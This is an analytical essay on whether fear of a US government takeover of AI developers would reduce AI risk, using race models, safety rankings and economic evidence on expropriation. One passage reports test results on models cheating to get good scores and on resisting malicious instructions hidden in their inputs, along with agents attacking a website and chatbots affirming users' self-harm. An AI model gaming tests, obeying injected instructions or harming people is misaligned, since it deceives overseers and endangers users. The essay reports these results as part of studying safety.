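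Chinese developers could copy American ones, who were spending more every year, so their example doesn't show that frightening investors hardly affects AI progress. If fear of a takeover cut US investment by two-thirds, US developers would have far less to copy from anyone else. The fall in investment may also have hurt China more than the gap in months suggests, since better-funded Chinese developers might have caught up by now.

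The Chinese state replaced some of the private money. Tng and George find that state-linked investors took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. A Sichuan venture firm that invests in AI and chips told Caixin Global that state-owned capital now made up 90% of its backers (*Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over*, 2025). Caixin Global's *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem* (2026) reports that investment by Chinese venture and private equity funds rose by 32% in the first half of 2026, and that nearly 68% of it went into IT, chips and biotech.

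If the United States followed the same path, fear of a state takeover could help cause one. Private investors would hold back, developers would ask the government for money, and the government would receive shares in return. Much of the lost capability work would then resume at home under state ownership rather than move abroad.

### Is anywhere safer?

Investors who want to escape political risk need a country with less of it, but many governments are increasing their role in AI. Kalash (2026) gives several examples in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* India's government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. The European Union is raising money for large AI data centres, Britain treats data centres as critical national infrastructure, and the Gulf states invest in AI through their sovereign wealth funds.

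Most of these measures are far from a takeover. But they give governments a reason to care what happens to AI companies, and if a company becomes important enough, its new host government may want control too. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, expects countries that rely on foreign AI to seek more domestic control as the technology becomes more important to national power.

The more it costs to move a project, the safer the destination has to be. Suppose a project costs 100 to build at home and 110 abroad, and is worth 130 without political risk. If investors expect to lose 30% of its value at home, it is worth 91 there and they won't build it. If they expect to lose 10% abroad, it is worth 117 there, so the project moves. If they expect to lose 20% abroad, it is worth only 104 there, and nobody builds it. Less work therefore moves abroad when investors fear state takeover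 everywhere. A US seizure of a leading developer could create that fear by making seizures in other countries seem more likely.

China is the only other country with enough computing power to take on much frontier work soon, but investors who fear state control are unlikely to move their money there. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would rather steer AI companies than seize them, since a formal takeover could drive away the researchers who make them valuable. But the government can already direct them through licences, data rules, government contracts and access to computing power.

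Trying to leave could also bring on the takeover that a company wanted to avoid. The Cairo Review lists using foreign data centres or foreign ownership structures among the things that might make Beijing tighten its control. Chinese regulators have already vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up, citing technology export controls. If a US developer started moving its best models and researchers abroad, Washington would have a similar reason to act before they left.

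## Would less careful developers gain ground?

When one developer gives up work, another in the same country may take it on. This makes AI more dangerous only if the second developer creates more risk per unit of capability. Suppose a careful developer creates 2 units of risk per unit of capability and a careless rival creates 5. If fear of a takeover leads the careful developer to add 30 fewer units of capability and the rival adds 10 more, the careful developer's risk falls by 60 and the rival's rises by 50, so total risk falls by 10. If the rival adds 15 more instead, its risk rises by 75 and total risk rises by 15.

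The break-even leakage is the careful developer's risk per unit divided by the rival's, here 2/5, or 40%. Leakage would have to exceed 100% to do harm if the two were equally careful, but only 10% if the rival were ten times as risky.

This arithmetic leaves out changes in how careful each developer is. A developer may take more risks when a rival gets close, which can make AI more dangerous even if no work moves from one developer to another.

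### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

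Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how hostile the teams are to each other. If e is 0, they don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stops competing when these are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

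s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance is 70%.

The next table shows averages over all possible leads, with μ set to 1, the value at which a team that drops every precaution can only just close the largest possible gap in capability.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 |
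|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot to winning. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

### How fear of takeover could change the race

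Fear of a state takeover could drive some developers out of the race. It could also slow the leader and let the others catch up. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5.

| What fear of takeover does | Lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 40% |
| Drives out the third developer | 0.30 | 40% |
| Drives out the runner-up | 0.40 | 20% |
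| Drives out the leader | 0.10 | 80% |
| Lowers the leader's capability to 0.8 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Lowers everyone's capability by a fifth | 0.24 | 52% |

Whether having fewer competitors makes the race safer depends on which one leaves. Even if fear of a takeover cut every developer's capability by the same percentage, this race would become more dangerous, because the leader's advantage would shrink. If every developer lost the same absolute amount of capability, the lead and the risk would stay the same.

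But fear of takeover also makes winning less attractive. Suppose every developer expects the state to take a fifth of the winner's prize. Winning safely is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, while a rival's success is still worth 0.5. If the leader's safety is s and its lead is 0.3, the runner-up competes only if 0.8(s − 0.3) is more than 0.5s, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.8 before the runner-up tries to overtake it. The chance of disaster falls from 40% to 20%. Fear of takeover has this effect only if developers are racing for the money. People who want to win because they distrust their rivals may not care much who owns the company afterwards.

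A capability trigger could make the race more dangerous if officials published test results to show that they were enforcing it, because each developer would learn how close its rivals were. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams and e and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know none of the capabilities and 67% if they know all of them.

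The model is very simple. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, that the race happens once, and that every precaution slows a team down. It can show which way a change in the lead pushes developers, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### When does dearer compute make AI safer?

In the model above, capability is a matter of luck. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy it. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

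p = B X_p^β

s = A X_s^α / p^θ

Here X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how much extra compute helps. The key parameter is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance.

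Multiplying both uses of compute by a factor k multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by k^(α − θβ). Cutting both by the same proportion therefore makes the developer safer if θ is greater than α/β. In the paper, when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely under the same condition.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer with even odds of avoiding disaster halves its compute for both purposes. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 50% to 59%. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 46%. The developer uses half as much compute for safety in both cases, but when θ is high, the weaker model is so much easier to make safe that the developer is still more likely to avoid disaster than before.

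The paper does not estimate θ for frontier models. It gives self-driving cars as a case where θ could be low or even negative, because nobody wants to buy a car that performs well but crashes. If controlling a model gets much harder as the model gets smarter, θ is high and more expensive compute improves safety. People who worry most about alignment therefore have a reason to welcome higher costs, at least when those costs affect every developer equally.

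### What if one developer is more careful?

When developers differ, the result depends on why one of them is careful. Suppose one is careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve, its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Then a discount on compute does more for safety if it goes to the careful developer than to the rival. But if the two hold similar beliefs, or if any developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, helping the careful one can backfire.

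A developer may instead be careful because it thinks a disaster would be very bad. In that case, under many of the paper's assumptions, the discount does more good if the less careful developer gets it. That developer drops more precautions under competitive pressure, so an advantage lets it be more careful, and its careful rival won't drop many precautions to catch up.

If fear of takeover raised only the careful developer's costs, the effect would be roughly the same as giving its rivals a discount. In the model, that wouldn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. The danger would increase most clearly if the rivals were far more complacent and the danger came from whoever wins.

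A small cost advantage for one developer often makes a disaster more likely, but a large enough one makes it very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A takeover scare that left one rich company alone at the frontier might therefore be safer than one that gave it a slight edge. This assumes that the company would have no reason to keep improving its models without competition, which is hard to believe of any current developer.

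These results come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of input values, so they are not proofs. The developers in the model also value safety only because a disaster would make them lose money or the prize. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake might behave differently.

### Capital costs are not compute prices

A higher price for compute affects every developer that buys chips, but a higher cost of capital mainly affects those that need outside money. If fear of a takeover made capital more expensive for Anthropic and OpenAI, and they bought fewer chips as a result, the price of chips could fall, and a company with its own money could buy more of them.

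Unlike a higher compute price, the prospect of takeover also reduces the value of winning. Suppose owners expect to keep only 80% of the prize but would still bear the full loss from a disaster. Relative to the smaller prize, compute is 25% more expensive and the loss from a disaster is 25% larger. Developers would have the usual reasons to buy less compute and an additional reason to avoid a disaster. They would lose that additional reason if they expected the state to take over their liabilities as well.

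The compute-pricing model also assumes a fixed set of developers. Higher capital costs could make some of them drop out, and the effect would then depend on which ones leave, as the three-developer example showed.

### Who is most exposed?

Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on outside investors. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with profits from other businesses, although Google has sought outside money too. A company that invests its own money can still lose it in a takeover, so the condition for investing is the same. But a self-funded company holds back only if its own managers are worried, while one that depends on investors also has to persuade outsiders, who may know less about its relations with the government.

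Companies that refuse the government's terms may be more exposed to takeover than those that accept them, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War suggests. The government has less reason to take over a company that already gives it what it wants. But if the military comes to depend on one company's models, it has more reason to want permanent control of them.

A company can refuse military terms without being careful about AI accidents. Anthropic's remaining restrictions concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its position on military work is otherwise not unusually strict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine developers for a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses and then gradually reversed course. Still, a company that will give up a contract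 over a principle may also be more willing to delay a dangerous model. If so, threats against companies that refuse terms would tend to hit the ones most likely to show restraint.

### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a company's restraint can depend on its position in the race. The first version, from September 2023, listed capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic said it would pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the policy always had an escape clause. The clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections.

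Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic benefits commercially if people accept this argument.

According to an appendix, Anthropic will still delay, but its promises to do so cover only "highly capable" models. These are models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

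| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
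| A competitor adopts a better protection at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay if a less careful rival is close behind. But Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. Anthropic (2026) also says, in a list of the policy's revisions, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

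The policy does not say how large a significant lead is. Suppose a lead must exceed two months to count, and Anthropic is six months ahead but needs five months to make a model safe. Its lead shrinks by a month for each month it waits, so the policy would require it to wait for only four months, one month too few. If fear of takeover had already reduced the lead to three months, the policy would require a wait of only one month. Anthropic might still choose to wait longer.

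Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would have paused under the old policy either. They add that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly protections or a pause. On balance, they prefer honesty about the limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

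According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and some of the four now make restraint depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who graded the companies, says they now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". When developers' promises depend on each other, one company that loses its lead and keeps developing can free the others from theirs.

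### Which developers are careful?

The index is the broadest comparison. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas on a scale with a maximum of 4.3, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing catastrophe, its monitoring and control of its models, and its support for safety research.

| Developer | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
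| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

These grades, particularly in the area closest to catastrophic risk, give little reason to expect much more danger if money moved from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A move to Meta or xAI looks worse. The two highest-scoring companies are also among those that rely most on outside investors, which supports the worry that scaring investors would weaken the more careful developers.

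However, the grades have serious limits. They rest mainly on public information, so the experts cannot easily tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. The experts also could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company cooperated with the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, and a careful company could do badly on both. A low grade is also weak evidence of danger if a company's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

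Tests of the models themselves give a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. In 25 scenarios testing whether models would cheat to get a good score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, with Anthropic's models close behind. Google can therefore look like the most careful developer or one of the least careful, depending on the test and the model.

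Incidents do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits claiming that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then killed themselves. Dario Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not break the company's rules because a human made the final decision. Anthropic has also admitted lapses in its testing, including evaluations that left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities. Counting such admissions against companies would favour those that disclose little. xAI, for example, did not answer the institute's survey this time.

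### If the threat hits the fastest developers hardest

Fear of takeover might mainly slow the developers that are scaling most aggressively. In 2026, the US government seems to have restricted new models based more on their capability than on how careful their developers were. It restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which OpenAI initially offered only to "trusted partners" at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI faced this similar limit even though it had no public fight with the Pentagon comparable to Anthropic's. If threats of takeover follow the same pattern, the company with the most capable model will be the most exposed, whatever its safety record.

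A careful developer can also expand aggressively. Anthropic has the highest score in the index, but it has also made huge computing commitments. People who think speed is the main danger could welcome a fall in Anthropic's investment despite its score.

In the race model, slowing the leader adds danger because it narrows the lead that lets the leader be careful. Slowing it is more clearly beneficial if it would be reckless however far ahead it was. Suppose there would be an 80% chance of disaster if the leader won and a 50% chance if the runner-up won. A threat that stopped only the leader would then make AI safer. But officials would need to know which developer is reckless, and the evidence above shows little difference between the top three.

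A takeover trigger based on capability, applied to all the top developers, would require less of this knowledge. If the developers reached the threshold at about the same time, none would gain much ground from another's hesitation. Threatening to take over one company for refusing the government's terms would immediately give its rivals an advantage, even if they were no more careful.

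## Would safety and security spending fall faster than capability spending?

A developer that is short of money can spend less on making its models more capable, making them behave as intended, or protecting them from theft and sabotage. Critics of a slowdown caused by fear of takeover expect safety and security spending to fall most. One reason is that owners who may lose their company prefer investments that bring returns soon, and some safety work brings them very late.

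### Why late returns suffer most

Suppose investors see a 15% chance each year that the state will take the company and pay nothing. A return due in one year keeps 85% of its value, because there is an 85% chance that the owners will still have the company by then. A return due in four years has to survive four such years, so it keeps 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 52%. With a yearly chance of takeover q and a compensation share c, a return due in T years keeps

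c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^T

of its value. The table applies this to five things developers spend money on. The waiting times are rough guesses at when the average return arrives.

| Spending | Wait for the average return | Value kept, no compensation | Value kept, half compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | 3 months | 96% | 98% |
| Training run | 1 year | 85% | 93% |
| Hardening computers against theft | 2 years | 72% | 86% |
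| Data centre | 4 years | 52% | 76% |
| Long-range alignment research | 5 years | 44% | 72% |

Release testing pays off quickly because it lets the company start selling a model. Alignment research may take years to produce a method, and the company may not need it until its models are much more capable. Security hardening takes time, then protects several generations of models.

Safety spending appears at both the top and the bottom of the table, so this reasoning doesn't imply that it would be cut more than capability spending. The reasoning predicts that a developer worried about a takeover will keep testing and training models but spend less on data centres and long-range research. If most of its capability money goes into data centres and most of its safety money into testing, capability spending could fall faster.

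Whether the threat stops a project also depends on the project's profit margin. A data centre that would return twice its cost without the threat is still barely worth building if 52% of that return remains, but a research programme that would return one and a half times its cost is not worth funding if only 44% remains. Companies also capture only part of the benefit of alignment research, which makes it hard for such research to look profitable even without a threat.

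The calculation applies poorly to people who fund alignment research because they fear a catastrophe. They have less reason to care who owns the company in five years, since a good alignment method would still be useful to the state after a takeover.

### What a company can cut quickly

Data centres also have some protection against a state takeover of the AI company using them. A cloud company often owns the building and the chips, and could rent them to another customer. Alignment research lacks this protection because it is much harder to sell when half-finished.

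Contracts also affect what developers can cut. A commenter on *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post about what would happen if AI companies ran short of money, points out that developers can reduce training and research at short notice. The computers that run finished models cost much more and need years of use to pay for themselves. A developer that has already committed to paying for them will have to cut spending elsewhere.

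Suppose a developer has a budget of 100. It has committed 80 to computing contracts and spends 16 on other capability work and 4 on safety. If it has to save 5, the money can only come from the last two items, which total 20. Cutting both by a quarter reduces safety spending from 4 to 3 and total capability spending from 96 to 92. Safety spending falls by 25% and capability spending by about 4%, even though the managers cut both flexible items by the same proportion.

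This is a better reason than durability to expect safety spending to fall faster, at least at first. Anthropic's long computing contracts would leave it in roughly this position if its revenue or funding dried up. The effect should weaken as contracts expire and the company can decide how many new chips to buy. Safety researchers might also get some of the computing power the company has to pay for anyway, particularly if it has postponed a large training run.

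### How Chinese farmers treated land they might lose

There is good evidence that people invest less in the future of an asset they may lose. In *Hazards of Expropriation*, Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002) studied farmers in northeast China, where village leaders periodically took plots from some households and gave them to others. The farmers usually didn't know when this would happen, and on about two-thirds of the plots they didn't know when their contract would end.

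Jacoby and colleagues used a 1995 survey of 727 households in 31 villages to estimate each plot's yearly risk of reallocation. They based the estimates on how long households had held 2,898 plots, allowing for differences between villages and between types of plot. The median plot had an 11% chance of being taken away in a year, close to the 15% in the calculation above.

They then compared this risk with the use of two kinds of fertilizer. Organic fertilizer, mostly manure, dredged soil and rotted plants, takes days of work to collect and spread, but one application improves the soil for four or five years. Chemical fertilizer works for one season. If fear of losing land mainly discourages long-term investment, it should reduce the use of organic fertilizer but not necessarily chemical fertilizer.

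A 10% higher risk was associated with about 3.7% less use of organic fertilizer, but with no significant change in the use of either of the two chemical fertilizers. The result held after accounting for differences in household wealth, livestock, labour and village fertility.

A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. In 108 households that farmed both a private plot, which village leaders rarely interfered with, and a collective one, the private plots got a third more organic fertilizer and almost the same amount of nitrogen. Differences between families can't explain the gap, since the same family farmed both plots, but private plots also came with other rights, such as freely renting out the land, that might.

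The model behind the study shows why the lifetime of an investment matters. A farmer keeps adding organic matter until one more unit raises the value of the yearly crop by only

(r + h + δ) × cost of the unit

where r is the interest rate, h is the yearly chance of losing the plot and δ is the rate at which the benefit wears off. This is simplest when h stays the same from year to year. The next table takes r as 10% and shows how much higher the yearly return has to be when h rises from zero to 11%. The fertilizer's δ is a value that Jacoby and colleagues use, and the other two are guesses.

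| Investment | Benefit lost per year (δ) | Rise in required return |
|---|---|---|
| Organic fertilizer | 58% | 16% |
| AI chips | 20% | 37% |
| A lasting alignment method | 5% | 73% |

If alignment methods last that long, fear of takeover discourages research into them more than it discourages buying chips. But nobody knows how long they last. A method that works on today's models may fail on the next generation. If methods become obsolete that quickly, fear of takeover would discourage research into them less.

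Farmers in insecure villages spent about as much time maintaining their land as farmers in more secure villages, and were about as likely to rotate crops. Jacoby and colleagues suggest that maintenance may be yearly work with little lasting effect. Similarly, some of what a developer calls safety research may be routine work for the next release, which fear of takeover would do little to reduce.

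The loss to society was small. Guaranteeing farmers their plots for 15 or 30 years would have raised the value of the median plot by less than 1%, because organic fertilizer contributed little to the harvest. Villages rather than individual farmers also handled most of the expensive long-term projects, such as canals and terraces. This isn't very reassuring about AI, because the harm from developers neglecting alignment research depends on how much the world turns out to need it, and that research could matter much more than organic fertilizer did.

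### When a company has less to lose

Fear of takeover can also make a company more willing to gamble, because its owners have less to lose if the gamble fails. The standard example is American banks, which paid a fixed rate for deposit insurance however risky their loans were, so a bank could gamble while the insurance system bore much of the loss. One deterrent was that a bank that failed would lose its *charter value*, roughly the profits it could expect from staying in business.

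Keeley (1990) tested whether growing competition had weakened this restraint by making charters less valuable, in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. The data covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, according to Keeley's 1988 working paper of the same title. Falling charter values were associated with higher measures of bank risk, according to the summary of Keeley's result in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005).

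An AI developer could face the same temptation. Suppose a precaution costs 3 and prevents a 4% chance of an accident that would destroy the company. If the owners value the company at 100, the precaution saves them 4 on average, so they pay for it. If fear of takeover reduces that value to 70, the precaution saves them only 2.8, so they drop it, even though it would protect everyone else as much as before.

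This is compatible with the race model in the last section, where a smaller prize could make the leader more careful, because what a company gains from cutting corners differs in the two cases. Fear of takeover shrinks the prize for winning the race, so it should make a company less willing to cut corners to win. But it should make the company more willing to cut corners to save cash today, since the company keeps the full saving whatever the state does later and has less to lose if the cuts cause harm.

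The banking evidence is also less clear for later years. Furlong and Kwan studied banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value restrained them less in more recent years, even though the average charter had become more valuable. They think this is because banks held more capital by then, and because regulation and investors made risky banks pay more for funding. AI developers don't have to hold capital against accidents, so they may be more like the banks that Keeley studied.

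Lower profits can make a company more careful. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which banks with thinner margins make safer loans because they are in greater danger of failing, but are still more likely to fail overall. A developer close to bankruptcy might likewise avoid a risky release and still be unable to afford good security.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

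The law can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this limit makes people less careful. Someone with $30,000 would lose everything whether an accident made them liable for $30,000 or $100,000, so they treat the two accidents alike and have too little reason to prevent the larger one. They may also take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

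Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, y what its owners could lose and L the harm to others. Society would want the company to minimize x + p(x)L. If the company is liable for any harm it causes but y is less than L, it minimizes x + p(x)y instead. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 units of harm, and its chance is 10% with no spending on care and falls by about half for every 7 units spent.

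| What the owners could lose | Care they choose | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 1% |
| 500 | 16 | 2% |
| 200 | 7 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 10% |

If fear of takeover halves what the owners expect to keep, from 1,000 to 500, the chance of an accident doubles. If they expect to keep less than 100, they take no care. Shavell proves the general result that, under strict liability, owners with very few assets take no care, and above that point they take more care as their assets increase.

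Frontier developers are among the world's most valuable companies, but an AI catastrophe could do much more harm than they could pay for. If courts valued a life at $10 million, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value would cover 150,000 deaths. The owners would therefore have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents even without the threat of a state takeover, and fear of a takeover makes this problem worse.

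However, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses earlier work showing that people who can't pay for all the harm they cause may take too much care in some circumstances. Money spent on care is no longer available to compensate victims, so a company near the limit of what it can pay may partly be spending money that would have gone to them. The paper argues that this excessive care can't occur when precautions make accidents less severe but not less likely. One such precaution would be a system that shuts down a rogue model quickly.

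The effect on safety spending also depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the care the law requires owes nothing after an accident, which gives it a strong reason to meet the standard. Suppose the law in the example requires the 23 units of care that are best for society. Owners with 500 to lose then take all 23, since taking 16 and remaining liable would cost them about 26 on average. They keep meeting the standard until they have less than about 370 to lose. So if courts can define proper care for AI, companies may not cut safety much until the fear of takeover is severe, but defining it is hard when experts disagree about what would make a powerful model safe.

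### When fear makes a company more careful

A developer that fears a takeover has a reason to prevent serious accidents, because one could provoke a takeover. Suppose a company is worth 100 to its owners, and a precaution costing 3 would reduce the chance of a serious accident this year from 10% to 5%. If an accident would cost the company only 20 in lost sales and damages, the precaution saves 1 on average and isn't worth buying. If an accident would also lead the state to take the company without compensation, the owners would lose all 100, so the precaution saves 5 on average and they buy it.

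But this works only if avoiding accidents lets the owners keep the company. If they think there is a 50% chance that the state will take it whatever they do, it is worth only 50 to them. The precaution then saves them only 2.5, so they again choose not to buy it. The threat of takeover therefore encourages safety spending when it is tied to accidents, but discourages it when it has no connection to safety.

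Most of the US government's threats in 2026 had little to do with safety, so a developer that wanted to avoid them had more reason to cooperate with officials than to spend more on alignment. Even a threat tied to accidents has a drawback, because it gives a company a reason to hide its accidents.

Customers also limit how far a company can cut safety and security spending. Businesses won't give confidential data to a company that might leak it, or let an agent work unsupervised if it might delete their files. A safe model can also sell better than an unsafe one. Owners would want some security even if they didn't care what a thief did with their model, because a thief who copies it takes something valuable from them.

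When customers pay for safety, it is mostly to protect themselves. They can notice an outage or a leak, but they have little reason to pay extra for research that might stop a future model from harming strangers. Competition for customers therefore does more to preserve spending on release testing, reliability and ordinary computer security than on long-range alignment research.

The law could require companies to take more precautions. Shavell notes that direct safety regulation helps when companies can't pay for the harm they cause, because they have to take the required precautions before they can operate. But regulation works only as well as the rules officials can devise, and officials can more easily require a test or a locked server room than a breakthrough in alignment.

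### What developers are known to spend

The public can't yet check whether safety spending falls faster than capability spending, because developers disclose so little about safety spending. The Future of Life Institute's experts couldn't assess security budgets either. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could count the cost as safety or capability spending.

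In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* mentions that OpenAI later ended the team. The company was not short of investors at the time. Long-range safety work can therefore be cut even when capital is plentiful, so a fall in safety spending after a takeover scare would not prove that the scare caused it.

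In 2026, Anthropic transferred some engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This counts against the idea that a company under pressure always cuts security first. It also fits the argument about customers, who would quickly notice problems in any of these three areas, which do not include long-range alignment research.

The staff transfer is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if it ran out of money, because investors were eager to fund it that year and it could afford to improve its security without giving up much else. It also doesn't show whether total spending on safety and security went up, since the engineers' previous work may have mattered for safety too.

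In a real funding shortage, shareholders might well respond to a falling share price by asking managers to spend less on the safety commitments that Anthropic's prospectus lists as a risk. The co-founders and the trust have enough control to help the managers refuse, unless the state had already taken their special shares.

Outsiders would probably notice some cuts more than others. If a company stopped testing its models before release, independent evaluators and customers might find the faults within weeks, but hardly anyone outside would know if it closed a research project meant to produce results in 2031. A company trying to save money without a scandal would therefore have another reason to cut the work that would take longest to produce results.

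### Donors who own AI shares

Much safety research happens outside AI developers, in universities and nonprofits that depend on donations. Some donors made their money in technology and still own shares in AI companies. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has been one of the field's largest funders and was thought in 2024 to still hold shares in Meta. Other donors have stakes in Anthropic.

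Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 40% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% of its wealth each year. If fear of takeover halves the price of those shares, the foundation's wealth falls to $8 billion and its yearly donations fall from $500 million to $400 million. Outside researchers would lose a fifth of this funding just as developers were looking for savings. The foundation could give away a larger share of its wealth for a few years, but it might also become more cautious.

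Cheaper computing could make up for part of the loss. If developers had built too many data centres, chips would become cheaper to rent, and a researcher with a smaller grant might be able to run as many experiments as before. The discussion of the forum post also raises this possibility, but with some alarm, since the low prices would also help researchers trying to invent more capable kinds of AI. Cheap chips also wouldn't help a nonprofit that mainly needed to pay salaries.

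Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy known as *mission hedging*. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donors have more to spend on safety when the danger is greatest. If AI stalls, they have less money, but the danger is also smaller. The strategy works as long as share prices and danger rise and fall together.

A takeover could break that connection. If the state took over the leading developers, paid their shareholders poorly and then sped up the research, AI would become more dangerous while the donors' shares lost most of their value. Fear of a takeover could have a similar effect by reducing share prices long before lower investment slowed AI progress. Donors who worry about this can sell some of their AI shares while the price is high, and Anthropic's stock market listing should make that easier, but they would then have less to give if AI advanced quickly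 under private ownership.

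## When would the net effect be a benefit, and are there better brakes?

Fear of a state takeover reduces capability work, but it may also move work to less careful developers and cut safety spending. It does more good than harm if the reduction in capability work lowers risk by more than the other two effects raise it.

### Adding up the effects

Suppose capability work at home falls by a fraction d and leakage, the share of it that reappears elsewhere, is L. Each unit that moves creates ρ times as much risk as it did at home, and the risk from each remaining unit of home work rises by g. As a fraction of the initial home risk, the total change is

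(1 − d)(1 + g) − 1 + Ldρ

The last term is the risk from work that has moved, and the rest is the change in risk at home.

The following illustration uses made-up values of d = 20%, L = 30% and ρ = 1.5, because the evidence doesn't settle any of them. Nobody has measured how much fear of takeover would slow capability work, leakage probably starts low and grows, and differences in how careful developers are would be hard to estimate. The illustration also assumes that risk per unit is inversely proportional to the ratio of safety spending (including security) to capability spending, so halving that ratio doubles the risk.

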